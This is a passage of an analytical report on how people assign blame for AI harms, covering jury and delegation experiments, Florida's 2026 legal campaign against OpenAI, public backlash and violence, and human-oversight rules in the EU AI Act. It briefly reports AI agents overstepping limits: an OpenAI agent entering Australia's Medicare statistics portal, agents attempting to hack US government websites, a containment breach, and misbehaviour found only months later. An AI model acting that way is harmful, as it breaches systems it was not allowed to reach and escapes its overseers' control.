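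Much of the difference between 73% and 27% therefore reflects a moral disagreement about what a deployer owes. A juror who keeps the old balance has not turned against the victim, but an account holder who thinks companies should be held responsible for what their agents do could still object that the deployer was treated too leniently.

Each measure can mislead, so 27% is not simply the more cautious estimate. The absolute measure can count leakage when a juror refuses to blame a company that did nothing wrong, which is what the facts implied about the company in the fake kidnapping. The proportional measure fails when a juror has blamed the AI *instead of* the company, because the company's share starts at zero and scaling it up leaves it at zero. The juror who gave the AI 65% for deleting the files and the company nothing could have moved all 65 points to the victim and the user without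 producing any overall proportional leakage. Danaher warns about this kind of case, in which a machine attracts blame on a company's behalf.

### How far the jury results can be trusted

Blame that moves to a victim may be fair. The victims in these cases had all contributed to their loss, for example by leaving shared files without a backup. Across all the verdicts, jurors tended to follow their own judgements about who had a duty to prevent the harm and who could have prevented it. When one party had more of these two grounds for blame than another, jurors gave it at least as much fault 84% of the time in the second round, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. This supports Malle and colleagues' Path Model and suggests that most jurors weren't looking for just anyone to blame.

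The writer whose manuscript leaked has the strongest case that he was treated unfairly. He should have sent a link that didn't allow downloads, but the facts implied he was only about 10% at fault, and the juror in the example assigned him 25%.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had no control group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still an option. People sometimes change their minds when they answer a question again. The researchers reminded participants of their earlier answers, which rules out forgetting but not reconsideration. The juror who lowered the company's fault from 40% to 30% must have been doing more than reassigning the AI's 15 points. The 292 verdicts in which jurors had assigned the AI no fault could serve as a rough substitute for a control group, because excluding the AI gave those jurors no reason to change anything. If they also often moved blame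 from the company to the victim, much of the apparent leakage would be ordinary reconsideration.

The 27% figure also rests on only 95 verdicts, so its margin of error is about nine points either way, and slightly more because some jurors supplied two. The 26 verdicts behind it are about 7% of all the usable ones, so by this measure most jurors either had no AI blame to leak or kept it from leaking. The participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and they decided alone, without the discussion that might correct a real juror. Their percentages measure fault, so they don't show whether anyone wanted the user or the victim punished.

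### When jurors learned what their verdicts would cost

A juror who wanted a company to pay could change the fault percentages to make it pay. In the third round, two thirds of participants learned one of four rules under which a small change in fault can make a large difference in money. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault gets nothing. A milder version excludes only victims with at least 50% of the fault. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole award from any one party at fault, and a milder version applies only to defendants with at least 51% of the fault. The other third learned rules without such thresholds. Everyone saw a calculator that converted their percentages into dollars.

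Among jurors who learned a rule with a threshold, only 10 of 258 verdicts moved across it, nine of them in the victim's favour. In the comparison group, three of 131 verdicts crossed a threshold the jurors had not been told about. When Nguyen and colleagues combined the four rules and adjusted for the earlier verdicts, the chance of an outcome that favoured the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). No rule had a clear effect by itself.

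Some of the changes look deliberate. One juror lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, exactly enough to preserve his compensation, but kept essentially the same explanation. Another raised the company's fault for the leaked manuscript from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the whole award. This juror justified the change by assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, a detail that was not in the case. None of the jurors who moved a percentage across a threshold and gave a reason mentioned the money.

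The researchers take the small effect as support for applying joint and several liability to negligent deployers and users of AI, but the test was fairly weak. Jurors did not know whether the user could afford to pay, so they had no particular reason to make the company pay for him. Many verdicts were also too far from a threshold for a small adjustment to matter. Only 23% of the relevant verdicts gave the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault, the range in which the researchers expected jurors to be tempted to protect the victim from contributory negligence.

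### Hiding behind a machine

The jurors were judging a company after its product had caused a loss, but a manager can also hand a decision to an AI system beforehand, hoping people will blame him less if it goes wrong. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether this works.

They brought 149 people into a laboratory at a German university. Each person solved ten picture puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. Depending on the group, the delegate was either another participant or an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose bonus was at stake could then raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to 40 units, or €4. These were the average changes after a failure:

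| | Chooser used own answers | Chooser delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate was a human | +7.29 | +8.26 |
| Delegate was an algorithm | +8.53 | +12.96 |

Choosers who delegated to the algorithm did 4.4 units (44 cents) better than those who relied on themselves (p = 0.041). Those who delegated to a human did only 1.0 unit better, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.559). According to the paper's abstract, people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

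That doesn't follow, because a significant result and an insignificant one may not differ significantly from each other. Feier and colleagues report no direct comparison, but one can be estimated from their p-values. The difference between 4.4 and 1.0 has a standard error of about 2.7 units, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.2, so it could easily be due to chance.

All the averages were also rewards, so the typical chooser had no fine to avoid. When the algorithm succeeded, people who had delegated to it again earned more than people who had succeeded by themselves (27.0 units against 23.8), although this difference was not significant either. Participants may have thought that using the algorithm was sensible, in which case blame did not shift at all.

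Later papers have nevertheless cited the stronger conclusion. One of them, *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), also cites an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than to a human.

Other evidence suggests that delegating a decision to a machine can harm the person who delegates it. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) found that borrowers were less likely to repay a lender who had delegated the lending decision, especially when the delegate was an algorithm. The borrowers explained that the lender seemed to have made little effort. In *Ain't blaming you*, Ismagilova and Ploner (2025) found that investors' judgements of a financial agent depended heavily on the results, whether the agent had made the decision or left it to an algorithm.

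An AI adviser also doesn't protect people from punishment better than a human one. In Leib and colleagues' study, judges were equally lenient after selfish advice from either source. They spent more on punishing people who had been selfish after advice to be generous (6.1 points, against 5.4 for those with no advice), and again it made no difference whether the adviser was human or AI. A manager who ignores an AI system's warning may therefore face more punishment than one who received no warning.

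*Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the idea that delegating to an AI shields people from blame. People instructed a human or an AI agent how far to put profit ahead of accuracy when reporting die rolls, and false reports could cost a charity money. Another 300 people could then pay to flag an instruction, which cancelled the instructor's gain and benefited the charity. The more unethical an instruction was, the more often they flagged it, and for equally unethical instructions it made no difference whether the agent was a human or an AI. They flagged instructions to the AI more often overall because those instructions tended to be more unethical.

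So when people can see what someone told a machine to do, they seem to judge the instruction much as they would if it had been given to a person. In ordinary life, the instruction may be private or vague. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes experiments in which over 84% of participants cheated when they only had to set a machine a goal. The user's "make me some money" in the bank case is this kind of instruction, and it gives an observer little to object to, even if the user privately hoped the agent wouldn't be too scrupulous.

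People may also use machines to feel less responsible, whatever observers think. Hüholt and Szech asked participants to choose between a donation that would protect one child from malaria and one that would provide vitamin A to seven children, or to delegate the choice. In samples representative of Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated when the delegate was an AI, compared with 18.3% when it was another person. Those who delegated reported feeling less responsible than those who decided, and the difference was larger with an AI. Delegating may not have caused the feeling, since people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

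### Operators, victims and the people above them

None of the four jury cases included an operator. The nearest evidence is in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). In four studies with about 1,800 people in total, participants considered a two-member bank team that had made a lending mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story did not indicate which member was at fault. Participants held a human with an AI teammate 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, than a human with a human teammate, even when they had to imagine being that human themselves.

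In the experiments on shared driving, a human's presence lowered the machine's blame without clearly raising the human's. Here, participants did hold the human more responsible, which Nyilasy and colleagues attribute to a belief that the AI had less autonomy. The human had the same task in both teams, so if blame should depend on control, the extra points look like mild scapegoating. A participant could reply that a person can overrule software more easily than a colleague, which would be true in many real jobs. The researchers did not preregister the studies. They also measured responsibility rather than punishment, so it is unknown whether anyone would have punished the loan officer more.

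The evidence that victims become scapegoats is weaker. By the proportional measure, some blame moved to the victim in only 13 of the 95 verdicts, and because there was no control group, some of those shifts may be reconsideration. Still, in the jury cases, each extra point of fault cost the victim $1,000 under the rule most lenient to victims, and a single point could cost the entire award under contributory negligence.

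On balance, the experiments suggest that companies escape some blame, more than that people generally look for scapegoats. Most jurors who blamed the AI did not transfer its whole share to the deployer, but this counts as an escape only if the deployer should have answered for its machine. There is little evidence that people excuse a decision they can see just because a machine carried it out. In the bank case, the operator would probably take some of the blame that people would otherwise give the agent, and a manager whose decisions stayed out of the news would take very little.

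## Does public anger lead to excessive law or to attacks?

People who think a wrongdoer has escaped punishment can press for a harsher law or, much more rarely, take revenge themselves. Danaher warned of both. Events in 2026 offer some evidence on whether he was right, but they are harder to interpret than a jury experiment because people who file lawsuits, back bans or throw firebombs can have several motives.

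A law is excessive if legislators pass it because of one vivid harm and its burdens outweigh the safety it adds. Suppose the theft in the bank case led a legislature to ban every AI agent that can make payments. If such thefts are rare and the agents save millions of people time and money, the ban would be excessive. A rule requiring a person to approve any transfer above $1,000 probably wouldn't be, because it would prevent many of the same losses with little burden.

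Why people want a law is a separate question from whether it is excessive. They may want retribution, deterrence, or only prevention, in which case a technical limit on what agents can spend might satisfy them. A fine for gross negligence is retributive but can cost little, while a preventive law can be ruinously expensive. So a politician's tone, angry or calm, doesn't show whether a law is excessive.

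### Florida's campaign against OpenAI

Florida's actions in 2026 look like the best example of anger turning into law. They followed a shooting at Florida State University on April 17, 2025, in which a gunman killed two people and injured five others. The man accused of the shooting, Phoenix Ikner, had used ChatGPT. On April 9, 2026, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced an investigation of OpenAI and said the company's activities had "facilitated" the shooting (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*).

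The investigation became criminal on April 21, after prosecutors read Ikner's conversations with the chatbot. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), Uthmeier says that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Because ChatGPT is not a person, he is investigating OpenAI. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it.

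His office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting possible crimes to the police. It also asked for organisational charts from three dates, the last of which was the day of the shooting, and for a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. Those documents would help prosecutors work out who made which decisions.

The legal theory has an obvious problem because Florida's standard jury instructions require that a helper consciously intended the crime, and nothing Uthmeier has announced suggests that anybody at OpenAI intended a shooting.

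On June 1, he brought a civil suit against five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman. The suit's ten counts include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and he is seeking up to $10,000 for each violation of the state's consumer protection law, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). He alleges that the company ignored internal and external warnings and marketed a dangerous product to children. The Week's *Florida sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT harms kids* quotes him as saying "We're going to make them pay for hurting our kids."

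Florida and OpenAI then spent part of the summer disputing which court should hear the case. Breckenridge (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* that it was before Cannon, a federal judge, by mid-July. Florida asked her to send it back to state court and called OpenAI's arguments for a federal hearing "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

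On September 8, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes. The plan would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime (Reynolds, 2026, *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes*). It would mainly target companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. A convicted company could face large fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of its business in Florida. Uthmeier said the plan is "not a ban on AI." He also wants companies to be liable when their chatbots give medical advice.

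Three weeks later, on September 28, he asked for something closer to one, a temporary injunction, which is a court order that would apply while the June suit continues. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. He also wants the court to restrict the chatbot's humanlike manner, including its use of the first person, and to stop it from prolonging conversations to hold users' attention.

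The motion has little to do with the shooting. Uthmeier's evidence for halting development includes the Hugging Face attack, attempts by OpenAI's agents to hack US government websites, and an attack on RubyGems, a service for programmers. He also argues that OpenAI has asked for limits. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state's lawyers wrote, alluding to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company wants to work with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

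At the end of September, the halt was still a request, not an order. The criminal investigation was open when Uthmeier announced his proposed penalties. Legislators cannot consider those penalties until their regular session begins in March 2027, unless someone calls a special session.

### Whether Florida has gone too far

On one reading, public anger in Florida has led to a bill that goes further than the evidence supports. Reynolds mentions no requirement that a company be careless, let alone reckless, before a court could convict it. If the bill has no such requirement, a developer with excellent safeguards could be convicted because one determined user got around them, and so could a firm that only resells someone else's chatbot. The cheapest way for a small company to comply might be to stop serving Florida. Its honest customers there would then lose a useful product, while a determined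 criminal would find another one.

The alternative reading is that Florida is belatedly repairing a weak law. If existing law covers only helpers who wanted the crime to happen, a company could read a user's plans for a massacre, do nothing, and commit no crime as an accomplice. Several of the proposed penalties are also more practical than vengeful. A monitor would watch what the company does next, and payments would compensate victims. Uthmeier proposed all this nearly 17 months after the shooting, not in the initial anger that followed it.

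Whether the eventual bill is excessive therefore depends largely on whether it requires fault. Making it a crime to ignore a known and serious danger would be a fairly modest extension of existing law. If people could be convicted merely because someone else misused their product, the law would be excessive unless prosecutors were unusually restrained.

The request to halt development should be judged separately because its aim is mostly preventive. It rests partly on an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz (2026) point out in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. A Florida state judge would also be deciding how fast a Californian company may develop products for people outside Florida.

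A regulator who waits for injuries before acting on near misses has waited too long. OpenAI had already announced a pause in training its most capable models, so an order would have been less of a burden than usual. It would also have stopped the company from ending the pause whenever it liked. The order's effect would depend on what "independent safety guardrails" means. If it means that an outside expert must check the containment of risky tests, the July attack shows why someone might want that. If no test could ever satisfy the requirement, the order would be a ban.

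It is also unclear how much of this reflects the public's anger. Florida elects its attorney general, and the office was on the ballot in November 2026, so Uthmeier had a reason to sound tough whatever most voters felt. Other officials with similar information began by asking for documents instead of suing. The month he sued, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI, and New York's served a subpoena for records on advertising, health data, minors and other subjects, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

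The people with the most reason to be angry are using the ordinary courts. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It also argues that ChatGPT is not a product and so can't be a defective product. A woman whose husband died in the attack replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If OpenAI wins on these arguments, the families' suits could end without a trial on whether its safeguards were adequate, and the case for a new law would look stronger.

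### Australia, Waymo and a suit against the whole industry

Florida's campaign at least began with two deaths. Three other responses in 2026 followed much less harm, or none that anyone could see.

In June, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November his government was planning tougher controls on AI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

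If the government restricts AI agents in general because one of them looked at statistics, it will be reacting more to the insult than to the damage. But the delay of about three months is a problem, and a government has good reason, apart from anger, to want to know who has been inside its computers. A duty to report break-ins promptly would cost companies little, but it would solve only part of the problem, because OpenAI took months to discover some of its agents' misbehaviour and couldn't have reported it before then.

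On November 11, California barred the robotaxi company Waymo from running driverless cars on freeways, even though nobody had been hurt, according to the company. Several of its cars had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides across the country but kept running on city streets.

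Waymo's safety record suggests the ban could increase injury crashes. The company compared more than 270 million driverless miles with human driving and found 82% fewer injury crashes, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). If the same figure held on freeways and every passenger switched to a human driver for the same trip, human drivers would have 100 injury crashes for every 18 the ban prevented.

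The same numbers can't show whether the cars were safe near a closed lane. An average over millions of miles mostly reflects ordinary driving, and a car that misreads a police roadblock could kill several workers at once on its first serious mistake. Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by the end of November, one for a fault it couldn't yet fix. A short ban while engineers deal with a specific failure seems reasonable, but it would become excessive if it continued for a year after they had fixed the problem.

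More importantly for Danaher's argument, California imposed a strict rule when there was no victim to avenge. Officials probably saw dangerous behaviour and wanted to stop it. If a similar ban had followed a death, many people would have attributed it to public anger, though officials might have had the same reasons.

The widest demand came from Public Citizen and other nonprofits, which sued in San Francisco on November 12 to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Uthmeier had also used the companies' own words against them.

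A critic would say the nonprofits are using the public mood after a bad summer to stop an entire industry, including firms with better safeguards, and to deprive everyone who would have benefited from its products. A supporter would say legislators have left the greatest risks almost unregulated, and a consumer law is the only tool available. Which view is right depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe is, which has nothing to do with how angry people are. Either way, the suit aims to prevent a future disaster, so it is poor evidence of a wish to punish a past one.

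Of these responses, only California's is a rule that a regulator has already imposed, and the others are a proposal, a plan and two lawsuits. A legislature can still weaken a bill, and a judge can refuse an injunction, so it is too early to say that anger over AI harms has produced much excessive law.

### What happens to laws after disasters

The long history of legislating after disasters doesn't support a single answer. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how the public can come to demand rules for a danger that is small or poorly understood. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A dramatic case is easy to remember, so people talk about it, which makes it even easier to remember. Some people come to believe in the danger because everyone else seems to. Others have doubts but keep quiet because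 they don't want to seem indifferent to the victims. Activists, journalists and politicians who understand this process can start it deliberately.

One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood beside an old chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York. After it became national news in the late 1970s, the government moved hundreds of families away, and in 1980 Congress passed an expensive law to clean up toxic waste. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the scientific evidence of harm to the residents was weak. They want institutions that slow legislators down and make them compare risks, but they accept that public alarm can also draw attention to a real danger that officials had neglected.

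The Elixir Sulfanilamide case shows how much good public anger can do. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. According to Carol Ballentine's history for the US Food and Drug Administration, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the law did not require the company to test whether the medicine was safe. Officials could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it had none. People were angry, and the next year Congress passed a long-overdue law that made companies show a new drug was safe before they sold it.

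Uthmeier's supporters could compare him to the officials who had to rely on a word on a label in 1937, since he is trying to fit a chatbot into a law about accomplices. An important difference is that the solvent itself killed people who took the medicine as directed, whereas at FSU someone chose to shoot, and OpenAI says the chatbot supplied only facts. Legislators would need to know how often ChatGPT changes what a violent person does, and they can't learn that from one case.

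Carrigan and Coglianese (2012), in *Oversight in Hindsight*, warn against the tendency to conclude after a disaster that regulation must have failed. Any rule short of a complete ban allows some risk, so an occasional disaster can occur even under good rules. Judging the rules requires looking at the harm they prevented and what stricter ones would have cost, as well as at the disaster. Likewise, a long spell without disasters doesn't show that rules are adequate. AI companies had no publicly known break-in like the Hugging Face attack before July 2026, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that their containment was good.

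Opinion polls make it even harder to attribute new rules to anger over the incidents of 2026, because most Americans already wanted more regulation before them. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 58% of American adults were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% were more worried that it would go too far. Pew did not ask whether companies deserved punishment, and people can support regulation without wanting to punish companies. The closest figures are still those of Lima and colleagues, whose participants wanted to punish manufacturers as well as machines but were judging invented cases.

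Awad and colleagues predicted too little pressure on carmakers, rather than excessive law, whenever a human driver had also made a mistake. Florida seems to contradict this, since the state pursued the company even though the human involved, a gunman, was extremely blameworthy. But the prediction was about how ordinary people judge car crashes, while the decision in Florida was made by an elected official who had a grievance and lawyers to act on it.

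The public can react too strongly to some AI harms and too weakly to others. A chatbot linked to a massacre gets months of attention, while a driver-assistance system that contributes to hundreds of routine crashes, each with a distracted human at the wheel, may get very little. The law would then be harsh on memorable harms and lax on common ones, and a general call for more or less regulation would not address that imbalance.

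### Attacks on cars, companies and people

Danaher's fear of vigilantism seems to fit what happened in Arizona in 2018. In the months after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, people in nearby Chandler threw rocks at Waymo's self-driving vans, slashed a tyre and tried to force vans off the road. In the *New York Times* report *Wielding Rocks and Knives, Arizonans Attack Self-Driving Cars* (2018), Simon Romero counted at least 21 attacks over two years.

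One of the attackers connected his anger to Herzberg's death. He pointed a revolver at the human safety driver in a passing Waymo van, and police recorded him as saying that he hated the cars and that Uber had killed someone. If this was revenge, it hit the wrong company and an employee who had nothing to do with the crash, as one would expect from scapegoating. But another man, who repeatedly drove his Jeep at the vans, was afraid of what the cars might do to him. He said he didn't want to be the company's "real-world mistake". The two-year count also includes time before Herzberg died, so it can't show that attacks rose afterwards.

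The burning of robotaxis is even harder to interpret. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed an empty driverless Waymo car during Lunar New Year celebrations, and someone set it on fire by throwing a firework inside. A Waymo car had hit a cyclist in the city a few days earlier, so revenge is conceivable, but the crowd's motive was unclear, and crowds have burned ordinary cars during celebrations for decades. In June 2025, people burned several Waymo cars in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids, and the slogans painted on the cars were about the immigration authorities. In both cases, people may have burned the cars simply because there was no driver to defend them.

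Violence against people in the industry became more serious in 2026. In April, US federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas with throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. They allege that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down, and that he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and advocated killing the heads of AI companies. That month, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a new data centre, and left a note that read "No data centers".

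If the prosecutors are right, the man from Texas wanted to prevent a catastrophe and to frighten the people he expected to cause it. The note in Indianapolis was about a building project. As far as the public evidence shows, neither he nor the note's author was angry that a court had failed to punish anyone for an AI harm. The attack on Altman's house also came before most of the incidents that made AI agents notorious that summer.

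Of these cases, only that of the man with the revolver fits Danaher's prediction at all well, and even he acted before prosecutors had decided whether to charge Uber. He may have been anticipating a failure of justice rather than reacting to one. If attackers mostly fear future harm, imprisoning an executive for past harm might do little to calm them.

### Paying to hurt people who use AI

Arson and shootings are rare, so they are weak evidence of what ordinary people would do. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) measured a milder form of hostility by giving people a chance to destroy someone else's money.

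The researchers first had 143 people in Britain complete five tasks that involved counting emojis in a grid, for a bonus of up to £1. Some had no help, while others could press a button to see a language model's answer. A second group of 491 people, selected to be representative of the UK, then decided whether to reduce the bonuses of workers with perfect scores. Each judge had 40 pence to keep or spend on reductions. Every penny a judge gave up took five pence from a worker, and nobody received the money. The judges made 13 such decisions, and the researchers carried out one at random.

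These are the average shares of the bonus that judges destroyed:

| Tasks on which the worker used the model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge saw the actual number | 10% | 14% | 18% | 25% | 30% | 36% |
| Judge saw only what the worker reported | 12% | 15% | 18% | 24% | 28% | 32% |

Judges also destroyed about 10% of the bonuses of workers who never had access to the model. Some people in such games destroy money for no obvious reason, so the increase from 10% to 36% for the heaviest users is a better measure of hostility to relying on AI than the 36% alone. Half of the judges destroyed no more than 20% of the heaviest users' bonuses, so a harsher group raised the average. Judges didn't need to be very committed to punish, because destroying 36% of a bonus cost them about 7 pence.

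Workers who said they hadn't used the model at all lost slightly more than workers whose judges could see that they hadn't. Niszczota and Grützner infer that judges suspected the first group of lying. The difference is about two percentage points, which is too small to support strong conclusions, but it might matter to a company that denies using AI.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about punishment after AI harms, chiefly because the workers had harmed no one. They used a tool that the researchers had offered them, got the right answers and took nothing from the judges. The judges seem to have been bothered that the workers earned the full bonus with little effort. They destroyed more of the money of workers they considered lazy (a correlation of 0.43), and Niszczota and Grützner think the hostility was aimed more at the users' character than at the technology. People who resent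 a colleague's shortcut would not necessarily want OpenAI's managers imprisoned.

The method may also have exaggerated the hostility. Each judge saw every level of AI use in random order, which made AI use the most noticeable difference between the workers. Judges could also only keep the money or burn it. The pattern was similar when the researchers looked only at each judge's first set of decisions, so the repetition can't explain all of the hostility.

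The result complicates Danaher's prediction. If people will pay to hurt AI users who have done no harm, some hostility exists before any accident or failure of justice. An attack that follows an AI accident could come from that hostility, with the accident as the trigger. The more often judges used language models themselves, the less their punishment rose with a worker's reliance on the model, so the hostility may also fade as more people use AI, whatever the courts do.

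### Testing whether unmet demand is the cause

Evidence for Danaher's prediction would have to show that the *absence* of punishment makes people want harsher laws or approve of attacks, and no published study seems to have shown this. Eng and Yam came close by studying whether people dissatisfied with punishing a machine would turn on innocent bystanders, but they did not study support for laws or violence. Every case from 2026 combines the absence of punishment with fear that the same thing will happen again.

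A survey experiment could separate the two. A representative sample would read that an AI agent had emptied several hundred bank accounts after a manager ignored a warning. Half would read that a court had convicted the manager, and half that prosecutors had dropped the case for a technical reason. Within each half, some would read that independent inspectors had confirmed the fault was gone, and the rest that it remained. In every version, the account holders would get a full refund, so that money couldn't explain the results.

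Participants would then consider several possible laws, each with an estimate of its cost and the number of thefts it would prevent. The researchers would record the highest cost each person accepted per theft prevented. This would measure excess directly, by revealing whether people will pay far more to prevent these thefts than to prevent the same loss from an ordinary burglary. Participants could also donate part of their payment to a campaign for one of the laws, and would say how much they sympathised with someone who vandalised the company's offices.

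If Danaher is right, convicting the manager should reduce support for costly laws and vandalism even when the fault remains. If fear is the main cause, repairing the fault should reduce that support even when the manager goes free. The researchers would need about 1,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small effect of conviction (0.15 standard deviations), and more to test whether conviction matters less once the fault is repaired. A second version of the experiment, in which a human employee emptied the accounts, would show whether people react differently when an AI does it.

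Expressing sympathy for a vandal is very different from throwing a rock, so researchers would also have to count real attacks. They could compare the number of attacks per mile driven, or per office, before and after prosecutors announce whether they will bring charges. Data from one city would not be enough. Chandler had slightly less than one recorded attack a month, so even if the rate doubled for six months after a decision not to prosecute, there would be about ten attacks instead of five, and chance could easily produce that difference. Pooling data from many cities would help if their police recorded attacks in the same way.

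The lawsuits over the FSU shooting might provide another test. Researchers could survey people in Florida and a neighbouring state before and after the judge decides whether to dismiss the lawsuits. If support for Uthmeier's criminal penalties rose in Florida after a dismissal, and rose most among people who knew about the ruling and thought OpenAI was guilty, that would be the first good evidence that unmet demand for punishment changes the law people want. The first survey would have to take place before the ruling, because people who already know the outcome tend to misremember how angry they were.

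## Designing the human overseer's job

Lawmakers and companies can make sure that somebody can answer for an AI system's mistakes by choosing the person in advance. They put a human reviewer between the system's output and its effects, an arrangement known as a "human in the loop". In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list nine roles for such a person. Some reviewers are there to correct errors, and others to explain decisions, slow the system down or keep their own jobs. In the accountability role, the reviewer is there so that a human is legally or morally responsible for the result. They suspect that many reviewers are there only to show that someone has done something about automation.

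A reviewer who can't catch an AI system's mistakes can still be blamed for them. An organisation that mainly wants somebody to blame therefore has little reason to make the reviewer's job doable.

The operator in the bank case had a slightly different job. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes people who take part in a system's ordinary work from people "on the loop", who supervise it and step in only when necessary. Someone on the loop has to notice a problem before acting on it.

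### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known rules on human oversight. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that moves money for a customer would probably fall outside that category. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

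- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely, with a "stop" button or something similar

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must also confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to someone being detained.

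The deployer has duties too. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. This answers part of Crootof and colleagues' criticism of the 2021 draft, which only required deployers to follow the developer's instructions. The draft didn't require anyone to train the overseer or give her any authority, and Crootof and colleagues feared it might end up "setting up that human for blame".

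Neither article limits how many decisions one person may review in an hour. A regulator could read "support" as including enough colleagues to share the work, but a company could choose a narrower reading that costs less. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams often assume that an organisational chart proves they have human oversight.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment delaying them took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

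### Whether reviewers catch errors

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, 14 emphasise the official's discretion to disagree with the computer, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that most of the evidence is against all three approaches.

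An organization can easily satisfy a rule against purely automated decisions by having someone approve everything. Giving that person discretion often makes decisions worse. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges overrule algorithms that assess defendants, but frequently to detain people whom the algorithm would have released. Explanations and training are the usual remedies, but explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. The remaining bias is a problem for Article 14, which asks that overseers be aware of the bias.

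Green thinks the difficulty is partly built into the job. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. He mentions an exception, a child welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

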